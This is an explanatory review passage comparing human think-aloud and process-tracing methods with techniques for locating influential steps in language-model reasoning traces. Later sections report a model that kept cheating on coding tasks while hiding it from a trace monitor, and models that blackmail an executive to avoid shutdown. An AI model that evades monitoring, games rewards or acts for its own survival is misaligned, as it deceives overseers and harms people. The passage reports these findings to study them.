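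Saul Sternberg avoided part of this assumption in 1969 with the additive factors method, which changes the difficulty of steps instead of adding or removing them. Suppose people must decide whether a digit on a screen belongs to a set they have memorized, and suppose blurring the digit adds 50 milliseconds to their response time and enlarging the set adds 100. If doing both adds 150, the two changes probably affect separate stages, one for recognizing the digit and one for comparing it with the set. If doing both adds 220, they probably affect at least one stage in common.

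Researchers can also vary the amount of work within one supposed process. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. *On Picturing a Candle* recounts that response time increased linearly with the angle between the objects, which Shepard and Metzler took as evidence that people mentally rotate one object until it matches the other. In all these experiments, though, the steps come from the theory. Anderson, Zhang and colleagues point out in *The Discovery of Processing Stages* that response time reflects only the total time of the stages.

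### Finding stages in brain scans

John R. Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to divide individual trials into stages, even when a trial lasts many seconds and the person says nothing until the end. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain. *Spatiotemporal analysis of event‐related fMRI to reveal cognitive states* (Fincham, Lee and Anderson, 2019) explains the method in detail.

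The method builds on hidden Markov models, in which a system passes through states that nobody can observe, and each state produces observable signals with certain probabilities. In speech, for example, the hidden state is the sound a speaker intends, and the signal is the sound that comes out. *Compositionality in neural control* explains that once researchers know how likely each state is to follow another and to produce each signal, they can compute the most likely sequence of hidden states from the signals. In the basic version, a state has the same chance of ending at every time step, so very short stays are the most common. Anderson's group used a semi-Markov version, which gives each state its own distribution of durations.

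The scanner imaged the brain every two seconds, dividing it into 47,315 small volumes. The blood response is slow and spread out in time, so Fincham and colleagues first estimated the brain activity that caused it. They then reduced each image to 20 numbers that captured about half of the variation.

The model assumes that every trial goes through the same *N* stages in the same order, although a trial may skip one. The chance that stage *i* lasts for *m* scans comes from a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail on the right:

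$$G_i(m) = \int_{2m-1}^{2m+1} \text{gamma}(t; v_i, a_i)\,dt,$$

where $v_i$ and $a_i$ set the shape and scale of the curve. Each stage also has a brain signature $M_i$, the average value of each of the 20 numbers during that stage. The closer a scan $F_j$ is to the signature, the higher its probability $P(F_j \mid M_i)$. For one particular way of dividing a trial, with $m_1$ scans in stage 1, $m_2$ in stage 2 and so on, the model multiplies all these probabilities:

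$$p(m_1, \dots, m_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ G_i(m_i) \prod_{j \,\in\, \text{stage } i} P(F_j \mid M_i) \Big].$$

A simplified, invented trial has four scans taken two seconds apart, two stages, and one number per scan instead of 20. The signature of planning is +1 and that of solving is −1. All durations are equally likely beforehand, and the scans read 0.9, 0.2, −1.1 and −0.8. If both stages occur, solving can begin at the second, third or fourth scan. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, these three possibilities have probabilities of 38%, 56% and 6%. In the most likely one, planning lasts two scans, or four seconds. But the second scan is ambiguous, and the probability-weighted average of the three planning times is about 3.4 seconds. Anderson's group used this average, so their estimates can be finer than the interval between scans.

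Since the signatures and durations aren't known in advance, the software starts with neutral values. It computes how likely each scan is to belong to each stage, re-estimates the signatures and durations from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the values settle. To choose the number of stages, the researchers leave out each participant in turn, fit the model to the others, and check how well it predicts the left-out participant's scans. They accept an extra stage only if it improves the prediction for significantly more participants than expected by chance.

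Anderson and colleagues describe applying the method to pyramid problems, which use an unfamiliar symbol for a descending sum, as in 5 $ 3 = 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. The method identified four stages, which the researchers named encoding, planning, solving and responding. These names were at first only interpretations of patterns of activity, but the length of each stage supported them. Planning took longer when the problem required a new approach, solving when it required more calculations, and responding when the answer needed more keystrokes. Encoding took about the same time throughout, as expected for problems that look alike.

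The Association for Psychological Science's *Distinct Stages of Thinking Revealed by Brain Activity Patterns* reports a later experiment with 80 participants that also found these four stages. Fincham and colleagues show four problems from that experiment that each took 14 seconds but divided the time among the stages very differently, so response times could not have told them apart.

To check the method, Fincham and colleagues applied it to an experiment where they knew when the task changed. Twenty people studied an arithmetic rule, watched for repeated letters, solved a problem with the rule, typed the answer and watched for letters again. A six-stage model placed the four boundaries between these phases with a typical error of 0.59 seconds, averaged over trials. The trials lasted 28 seconds on average. This check was easier than most applications because the phases involved different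 activities. The researchers also chose six stages because that was the smallest number that matched the known boundaries, whereas the prediction test gave twelve. Some of the twelve may be real steps within a phase, but in simulations the test sometimes gave more stages than the data contained.

Many mental operations take half a second or less, but fMRI averages brain activity over several seconds. For shorter tasks, Anderson and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG) to measure voltages on the scalp 250 times a second. They assumed that a brief peak in the signal marks the start of each important stage, and used a similar model to locate the peaks in single trials. Participants memorized pairs of words, then judged whether two words had appeared together. People respond more slowly when a word belongs to several pairs, and the analysis traced this delay to two stages, retrieving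 the memory and making the decision.

The techniques compare as follows:

| Technique | What researchers record | Resolution in time | What they infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Speech and writing | A phrase, or up to a few seconds | Knowledge states and operations |
| Retrospective report | An account after the task | Often only the order of events | Steps the person remembers |
| Information board | Boxes opened, order and duration | One box at a time | Search strategy |
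| Eye tracking | Position of the gaze | A few tenths of a second per fixation | Information the person is taking in |
| Mouse tracking | Path of the pointer | 10 to 20 milliseconds | Competition between answers |
| Response times | Time from question to answer | Milliseconds, but one value per trial | Stages that differ between conditions |
| fMRI with a hidden semi-Markov model | Blood oxygen in the brain | One scan every two seconds | Stages that last seconds |
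| EEG with a hidden semi-Markov model | Voltages on the scalp | 4 milliseconds | Stages that last a fraction of a second |

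## Can records of thinking be trusted, and do the lessons apply to models?

Psychologists have argued longer about speech than about any other kind of record they use. Critics of verbal reports mostly cite a 1977 article by the social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, especially a small survey about stockings.

### The stockings

Nisbett and Wilson ran what looked like a consumer survey, in which they showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

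A fuller account that the two published in 1978 gives the share of people who chose each pair, from left to right, as 12, 17, 31 and 40%, or 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If position had no effect, about 13 people would have chosen each pair. Together, the two right-hand pairs were chosen by 11 more people than this would predict, which is a rough minimum for the number of people influenced. The true number may be much higher, but we can't tell from the data who they were, so some of those who denied the influence may have been right.

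Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, not by consulting a memory of making it. The knit of a stocking, for example, is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. These judgements are often correct, but an outsider could make them equally well. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a long file on a job applicant, varying five facts such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and estimated how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the file estimated how such facts would affect a rating in general.

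| Rating | Correlation of readers' estimates with the true effects | Correlation of readers' estimates with observers' |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This is a good control, but the correlations are less reliable than they look because each covers only five facts, averaged over all readers.

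In a 1931 experiment, most people also failed to report what had helped them solve a problem. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier set a cord moving as if by accident, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later mentioned the hint, even after persistent questions. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited that hint and denied that the real one had helped.

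Nisbett and Wilson concede that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also accept that their studies don't rule out that people could be accurate, for example if an experimenter interrupted them during the process.

### The replies

Smith and Miller (1978) object that nothing could refute Nisbett and Wilson's theory, because it treats wrong reports as showing that people had no access to the process and correct reports as good guesses. They also argue that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that individuals can't detect. Each shopper made one choice, and even the experimenters could find the effect of position only by combining 52 choices. Nisbett and Lee Ross later answered that ordinary life has the same limitation. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) quotes a version of their answer in which people meet a warm teacher or a cold one, but never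 the same teacher acting both ways.

Smith and Miller also reanalysed the job-applicant data person by person and found small but significant correlations, with readers who reported an influence tending to be those whose ratings showed it. Later experiments gave each person many cases to judge. In one that MacCoun describes, 140 high-school students and their parents ranked 32 imaginary colleges, and people's reports about their own rankings were more accurate than their relatives' estimates, which meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard. But in another, women recorded their mood and its possible causes every day for two months, and their final account of what had affected their mood differed greatly from the statistical estimate and was almost identical to observers' guesses. The mood study was correlational, so the statistical estimate of the causes is uncertain too. Overall, the results suggest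 that people have some access to the causes of their judgements, but less than they think.

Ericsson and Simon accept most of the findings but dispute what follows from them. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and the intermediate results of their thinking. According to Ericsson and Simon, these are exactly what people report when they think aloud. Researchers in the studies of erroneous reports asked for something else. Some asked participants why they had behaved differently from people in another group, a comparison no participant had in memory. Others asked how participants would have reacted to different conditions, or waited long enough for the relevant memories to fade.

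Ericsson and Simon cite much better results for reports made during a task. In one card-sorting experiment, people announced a rule on each trial and then placed the card, and the placement contradicted the rule on only 11 of 34,408 trials. This shows that the reports closely matched behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the rules were already guiding people before they had to state them, because someone who has just announced a rule has a reason to follow it.

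It is also unclear what the shoppers got wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the causes of that process, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. Ben Newell and David Shanks made a similar point in 2014. If shoppers inspect the pairs from left to right and switch whenever the next one seems no worse, many will end up choosing a pair on the right. A shopper who reports choosing the last pair because it seemed the best would then be describing the process correctly, even though position influenced the choice.

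That defence doesn't work for choice blindness, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, or about a quarter at most when later remarks are counted. Many explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details that only the rejected photograph had, such as earrings, which can't have been the reason for their choice. But these explanations too were given after the choice, so the experiment doesn't count against Ericsson and Simon's claim about concurrent reports.

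### Does talking change the thinking?

Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) combined 94 comparisons between people who spoke during a task and people who worked in silence, with nearly 3,500 participants in total. Plain thinking aloud had an average correlation with performance of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent groups, and every kind of speaking tended to slow people down. These results matched what Ericsson and Simon had predicted.

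But effects in opposite directions can produce an average near zero. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four tasks. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the students chose between two gambles and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. Overall, accuracy across the four tasks did not differ significantly from working in silence. Ericsson and Simon's theory did not predict this pattern well. It implied that thinking aloud would not affect accuracy on the gambles but might affect it on a task with visual patterns, where the change was not significant. Russo and colleagues suggest that the students may have worked harder on the gambles because someone was listening, while speaking used memory they needed for the sums. They recommend that experimenters always include a silent group.

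The strongest evidence for harm comes from insight problems, in which people typically get stuck and then suddenly see the answer. In an experiment in *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993), students stopped after two minutes and either wrote down how they had been trying to solve the problem or did a crossword. The writers solved 35.6% of the problems and the crossword group solved 45.8%, which is a correlation of about −0.24 between writing and solving. A second experiment found almost the same gap and showed that the crossword had not helped.

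Because writing down strategies differs from thinking aloud, Schooler and colleagues then used standard think-aloud instructions. Speaking made people worse at insight problems but had almost no effect on problems that people solve step by step. The difference between the two effects corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. In a repetition of the experiment, the solution rate for insight problems was 35 percentage points lower among students who spoke than among those who didn't, and the two groups were within 2 points of each other on the step-by-step problems. Schooler and colleagues conclude that talking draws attention to what people can put into words and away from memory processes they can't describe.

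These effects are probably overestimates, because the think-aloud experiments used only three insight problems, and the researchers had picked the three with the strongest effect in the earlier experiments. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty compared 40 silent and 40 talking participants on a wider range of problems in *Verbalization and problem solving*. Speaking did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but the harm did not differ significantly between insight and other problems. Ericsson (2002) attributes such interference to procedures that prescribe what people should say instead of letting them express their thoughts freely. That explanation fits the experiments with written strategies better than those with standard instructions. Thinking aloud is mostly harmless, then, but researchers can't yet predict which tasks it will disrupt.

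### Gaze, boxes and brain scans

A record without words avoids some of these problems but has others, because researchers have to supply the meaning themselves. Where a person looks doesn't always show what they are processing. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe inserted a picture of a gorilla, many times larger than a typical lung nodule, into chest scans and asked 24 radiologists to search the scans for nodules. Twenty did not report the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. People can also attend to something at the edge of their vision without moving their eyes.

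Information boards give a clearer record of what a person has seen, but they change the task. In 1996, Gerald Lohse and Eric Johnson compared how people made the same kind of choice on a Mouselab board and with an eye tracker. People took longer with Mouselab and searched more systematically. Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch argue that hiding information in boxes forces people into slow, deliberate strategies, whereas people who see everything at once can combine many facts within seconds. If they are right, the board partly creates the strategy that the search index measures.

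Brain scans invite a different error. Researchers often see activity in a region, recall that the region is active during language tasks, and conclude that the person was using language. Russell Poldrack named this reverse inference and in 2006 calculated how much such an observation is worth. In a database of imaging studies, Broca's area, a region long associated with speech, was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language and in 199 of 2,353 that did not. These are rates of about 19% and 8.5%. If language was as likely as not beforehand, then

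$$P(\text{language} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{0.191 \times 0.5}{0.191 \times 0.5 + 0.085 \times 0.5} \approx 0.69.$$

The scan raises the probability from 50% to 69%, which is weak evidence. The inference would be strong only if the region were rarely active without language. Anderson's group had better grounds for naming its stages because it also had their durations. As with Broca's area, interpreting an SAE feature labelled "deadline" requires knowing how often it is active when the text has nothing to do with deadlines.

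With enough data, researchers can train a classifier to decode what a person saw or chose from brain activity, but the classifier may use patterns that the rest of the brain ignores. In 2016, Leor Katz, Jacob Yates and colleagues studied monkeys judging which way a field of dots was moving. Scientists had long known that neurons in a region called LIP predict such judgements, and many believed that the decision formed there. When the team silenced LIP with a drug, the monkeys' judgements hardly changed, but they became much worse when the team silenced MT, a region that processes motion. The activity in LIP contained the decision, but this task did not seem to depend on it, unless other regions compensated for the loss. A probe similarly decodes information from a model's activations, and its accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

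### Three tests

These disputes suggest testing a record for reactivity (whether producing it changes the thinking), veridicality (whether its statements are true) and completeness (whether it leaves out anything that mattered). Russo and colleagues treat omissions as a form of nonveridicality, but they need a separate test because nobody can find an omission by checking only the statements in the record.

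The gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker held that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains", and the evidence supports this. When Russo's students recalled their thoughts just after solving a visual puzzle, with only their answer in view, they made 74% fewer statements than while thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon describe a more direct test, in which people learned to sort items and wrote down their rule. A week later they sorted the items again, using only what they had written. Their second sorting matched their first less closely than it matched the sorting of strangers who used the same descriptions, so they had evidently known more than they wrote.

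| Test | How to check a person's record | How to check a model's record |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | Compare accuracy and time with those of a silent group | Compare the run with a copy in which nobody asked for the report |
| Veridicality | Change the reported cause, and compare the report with an observer's guess | Do the same over many reruns, and alter the internal state |
| Completeness | Let someone else do the task from the report | Let another model continue from the trace, and look for causes that it omits |

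### Reasoning traces and thinking aloud

A reasoning model's chain of thought resembles a think-aloud protocol, and some researchers have tested how far the resemblance goes. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Ryan Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested models with and without a chain of thought on six tasks where deliberating or talking makes people perform worse. The models also performed worse with a chain of thought on three of the tasks. One was face recognition, where Schooler had first found that describing a face impairs memory for it. The largest gap was 36.3 percentage points, between OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, and GPT-4o, which answered directly. Because these are different models, the chain of thought may not account for the whole gap. Results on the other three tasks were mixed.

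Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) found another parallel: reasoning models write more tokens on problems that take people longer. This suggests that trace length is a fair measure of difficulty, but it isn't evidence that a trace's contents are accurate. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) reject the comparison with human thinking. They cite small models that were trained to solve mazes using traces from other mazes and did about as well as models trained on correct traces. So a trace can improve answers without meaning what it appears to mean. The maze result doesn't show whether this often happens in large models, which learn from human writing first.

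The comparison between people and models works best where Ericsson and Simon's theory has a counterpart in models. People can report what they hold in short-term memory because the next step of their thinking uses it. A model doing a long calculation likewise needs its intermediate results for later steps, so its trace probably contains at least some of the working. On an easy question, the model may have the answer before it writes anything, and its trace may then resemble the shoppers' explanations. Nisbett and Wilson's observer control also applies directly to models. If another model, given only the prompt and the answer, writes an equally accurate explanation, the first model's explanation is not evidence that it can access its own processing.

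In other respects models are easier to study than people. A researcher can restart a model from any point in its trace, with the same weights and context, as often as the budget allows. If a model has to choose among four identical products, the researcher can shuffle their order and repeat the choice a thousand times, without earlier runs affecting later ones. This shows how position affects a single decision by one model, which nobody could measure for a single shopper. Reactivity is also easier to control, because the researcher can copy a run at turn 30, ask the copy for its reasons, and let the original continue undisturbed.

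The silent group has no good equivalent for models, however. Someone who works in silence still thinks in steps, but a model that has to answer at once loses both the steps and the record of them. Russo and colleagues list hearing one's own voice as a possible way that speaking affects thinking. This is a side effect in people, but a model's later steps depend on the text it has written, even when that text is false. If a model gives the wrong reason for an edit in turn 3, it reads that reason in turn 4 and may act on it.

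Training further weakens the comparison. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model during training whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its trace. With enough pressure, the model continued to cheat on coding tasks but stopped writing that it intended to. People are also careful about what they say when someone is listening, as Russo's students may have been with the gambles. But Ericsson and Simon could assume that short-term memory works in much the same way in every participant and doesn't change from one decade to the next. A developer can change how a model's text relates to its processing with one training run, so even if one version's traces pass the three tests, researchers can't assume that the next version's will.

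## Which steps of a long trace changed the outcome?

Researchers can test whether a given step changed the outcome by having the model continue the trace many times with the step and many times without it, then comparing the outcomes. They only need a way to make the model continue supplied text, not access to its activations.

### Choosing the unit

A researcher first has to decide what counts as a step, as with Waterman and Newell's transcripts. The smallest option is the token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) describes resampling from alternative tokens along a text and using statistical models to find the tokens where the distribution of outcomes shifts. Uncertainty is a poor guide to which tokens matter, although testing only those where the model was uncertain would save work. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that is uncertain between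 "company" and "company's", a choice that makes no difference to the outcome.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue for using sentences as the unit of analysis because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to mix several reasoning steps. The advantage over paragraphs is moderate. In a check on 100 traces in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), splitting the text into sentences increased the share of units with a single kind of mental process from 73% to 89%, but also the number of units per trace from 112 to 182.

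For conversations and agents, the turn is a natural unit because it ends in something that affects the world outside the model. The phase is a larger unit. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) uses a theory of how people solve mathematical problems to divide traces into episodes with different functions.

| Unit | What it can locate | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
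| Token | The exact word where continuations part | Ideas that take many tokens to express |
| Sentence | One calculation, plan or doubt | Ideas that the model repeats elsewhere |
| Turn | An action or reply | Which part of the turn mattered |
| Phase | The overall course of the work | A single slip within the phase |

### Resampling step by step

One problem in *Thought Anchors* is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model is initially on track to answer 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In sentence 13 of one trace, the model switches to converting the number to decimal and then to binary.

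To measure the importance of sentence 13, Bogdan and colleagues cut the trace just before it and draw 100 rollouts. Each begins with a replacement sentence and runs to a final answer. They draw another 100 rollouts from a cut just after sentence 13, so that these all contain it. Some replacements in the first set may also propose converting to decimal. If most of them do, the two sets will end in similar answers even when the idea is decisive. The researchers therefore turn each sentence into a vector with a language model and discard replacements whose vectors are too similar to the original's, using the median similarity in their data as the threshold. Finally, they compare the answers in the two sets. In their notation,

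$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big],$$

where $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ its replacement, $A_{S_i}$ the final answer with the original and $A'_{S_i}$ the final answer with a replacement. The sign $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

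$$D_{\text{KL}}[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

Suppose that without a given sentence, 30% of rollouts end in the answer 19 and 70% in 20, and that with it, 80% end in 19 and 20% in 20. The sentence's counterfactual importance is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. A sentence that doesn't change the percentages scores zero.

### Plans, doubts and calculations

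Bogdan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model from DeepSeek, ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems. They chose ten problems that it solved 25 to 75% of the time, because resampling is uninformative if every rollout ends the same way. For each of the ten, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They used GPT-4o to sort the sentences into eight types. About a third were calculations and a fifth recalled facts, while plans and expressions of uncertainty (which include backtracking) made up roughly 15% each.

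Plans and expressions of uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than calculations or recalled facts. Bogdan and colleagues call such influential sentences thought anchors. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, ranks calculations highest. These results are compatible because once the model has decided to convert the number to decimal, it will almost always do the arithmetic. The calculation therefore changes what the model could answer immediately, but not the answer it would eventually reach. The older method also misses sentence 13 in the example, because at that point the model has a plan but no result.

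Ten problems are a narrow basis for general claims. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ran a larger test with 1,800 responses from each of three sizes of the open model Qwen3, plus a smaller set in which one of them reasoned at length. They treated paragraphs as steps and drew 50 rollouts at each. They also replaced the KL divergence, which doesn't show whether a step moved the model towards an answer or away from it, and which can rise when probability merely shifts between two irrelevant answers. Their measure is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

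$$\text{advantage} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{text up to and including the step}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{text before the step}).$$

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it very probably changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps written by the smallest model met this standard, and even fewer did when it reasoned at length. In correct responses, expressions of uncertainty were often consequential, as in *Thought Anchors*, but calculations were also often consequential for the model that reasoned at length.

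Readers can't easily tell from the text which steps changed the outcome. In one geometry trace, the model twice suspected a mistake. The first suspicion had no effect, but the second time, the model looked at the coordinates of a particular point, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues asked language models to find the consequential steps by reading the traces, and the best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the rollouts allowed. Judges trained for the task did much better on incorrect responses but remained poor on correct ones.

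### Two measures from attention

Bogdan and colleagues also used attention to look for important sentences. For each attention head, they averaged the weights between every pair of sentences, then measured how much attention each sentence received from later ones at least four sentences away. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few sentences. Heads that did so on one half of the problems tended to do so on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks. Disabling them reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads, which suggests they are useful. However, a sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it receives.

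A high attention weight doesn't prove that a sentence had an effect. For their other measure, the researchers therefore blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. The result is a map of which sentences depend on which earlier ones. In the binary-digits trace, the map links sentence 12 (the decision to recheck the answer 20) to sentence 43 (the discovery that 19 and 20 conflict) and sentence 66 (the explanation of the error). Like patching, blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, which may distort the result.

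The measures agree only weakly. The attention a sentence received from receiver heads correlated at 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in the rollouts. The effect of blocking attention to a sentence correlated at 0.20 with the same rollout measure, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because the measures capture partly different things and the rollouts are noisy. Still, a correlation of 0.2 leaves about 96% of the variance unexplained, so none of the measures can replace another.

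In a five-day course project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the methods to 18 invented criminal cases on which a model's verdicts varied. They also found little overlap between the sentences that different measures picked out, though they used different models for different measures, which could explain some of the disagreement. The one correlation they report, between attention and resampling importance, is 0.23. This is almost the same as the figure in *Thought Anchors*, so the contrast they draw with high correlations in that paper is doubtful.

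Their results differ on which types of sentence were most often anchors. In the legal traces, the anchors were mostly recalled facts rather than plans. The ranking of sentence types in *Thought Anchors* may well be specific to mathematics, because solving a math problem depends on finding a method, while reaching a verdict depends on weighing many facts.

### Eighty million tokens

Consider a trace of 200 sentences, with an average of 4,000 tokens still to come after each cut. With 100 rollouts per sentence, the model has to generate

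$$200 \times 100 \times 4{,}000 = 80{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

to analyse this one trace. This already includes a saving, because the rollouts that start just after sentence 13 also serve as the "without" set for sentence 14. A trace ten times as long has ten times as many sentences and ten times as much text after each, so it costs a hundred times as much, or 8 billion tokens.

A hundred rollouts is also a small sample. If half of them reach the correct answer, that share has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 7. A test can easily miss a real change of 10 points. If 200 sentences have no effect, about ten will still pass the usual 5% test by chance. Du and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting a series of flat stretches and jumps to the whole trace, pooling data from neighbouring steps.

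Researchers studying a kind of sentence can use fewer rollouts per sentence, because they can average over many similar sentences. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches*, the successor to *Thought Anchors*, for a model that decided whether to interview job applicants. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, drew one rollout per sentence, grouped similar sentences and averaged the effects within each group. Sentences that described the applicant as overqualified pushed the model strongly towards rejection. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

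Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid generating text altogether. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt and the trace into units, usually sentences. It deletes one unit at a time, feeds in everything else as it stands, and records how probable the model finds each later unit. It then fits a linear equation for each unit $y_t$ of the trace:

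$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\, \mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, \mathbb{I}(y_\tau).$$

Here $x_s$ is a unit of the prompt, $y_\tau$ is an earlier unit of the trace, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it has been deleted. The log-probability is averaged per token, so longer sentences don't automatically score lower. In the basic version, which has no penalty on the coefficients, $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the drop in the log-probability of unit *t* when unit *τ* is deleted.

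AttriCoT needs one forward pass per unit. If the 200-sentence trace is 8,000 tokens long and the prompt has five sentences, that is 205 passes and about 1.6 million tokens. This is a fiftieth of the resampling total, and the tokens are also faster to process because the model reads them in prefill mode instead of generating them.

The saving depends on several assumptions. The equation adds up separate effects, so if either of two sentences would be enough to support a conclusion, deleting one at a time may make both look unimportant. Deletion can also leave a text that the model would never have produced. Most importantly, the rest of the trace stays fixed, so AttriCoT measures how much a sentence supported the text that followed, whereas resampling shows where the trace would have gone without it. Sentence 13 could have a modest AttriCoT score and still have determined the answer.

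Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with the attention-blocking method on four models and five datasets, and AttriCoT did better in nearly every case. On grade-school mathematics, it beat the better version of that method by 3 to 19%. The test deletes the units that a method ranks highest and measures the fall in log-probability. AttriCoT computes almost exactly the same quantity, so the test somewhat favours it.

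### Models that repair their reasoning

Reasoning models often still reach the correct answer after someone changes their trace. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models on 600 mathematics problems and several hundred from science and logic. They interrupted each trace at five points and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, inserting a false mathematical fact, or replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. They then sampled eight continuations. In most conditions, the majority of continuations were still correct for nearly all problems, though early changes did more harm and the smallest model recovered least well. All nine models had solved every problem before the changes, so recovery may be worse on harder problems.

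The models typically recovered by expressing doubt. After a passage about slavery and the American Civil War, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to its two-digit number. These expressions of doubt became much more frequent right after a change and fell back to their normal rate within about five sentences. Recovering from the Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning by an average of more than 200%.

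The most harmful change was having another model paraphrase the trace so far, which kept the meaning but removed most of the expressions of doubt. The original model continued in this more confident style, often wrote much less, and made more mistakes. A researcher who tests a sentence by rewording it may therefore be measuring the effect of a change in tone.

If removing a sentence doesn't change the answer, the sentence may have been irrelevant, or the model may have generated the same idea again later. To separate these cases, Macar and colleagues resample the trace from the removed sentence, and resample again wherever the idea comes back, until it stops reappearing. They call the number of interventions this takes the sentence's resilience. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only rollouts in which the idea never returns.

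They applied this to a well-known test in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail, and their traces often contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". In 20 blackmail traces from each of four models, these sentences disappeared after one to four interventions, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (importance of 0.001 to 0.003). Plans were harder to remove and had a much larger effect.

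The result for plans is less surprising than it looks, because a trace that never mentions a threatening email is unlikely to end with one. The result for self-preservation is more informative because it shows that the written appeals to survival did not drive the blackmail, although Macar and colleagues point out that an unwritten motive could still have done so.

The same team also tested whether the source of an inserted sentence changes its effect. They inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical considerations. Some were handwritten, or came from other models or from the same model's other traces. Others came from resampling the model at that exact point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning. The resampled sentences changed the outcome much more, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model's immediate response differed less. It ignored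 11% of the resampled sentences and about a quarter of the others, but it changed its plan after 67% of the resampled sentences and 62 to 65% of the others. Handwritten edits can therefore make a step look less important than it is. However, researchers can't use resampling to test an idea that the model never produces.

### A hint without a turning point

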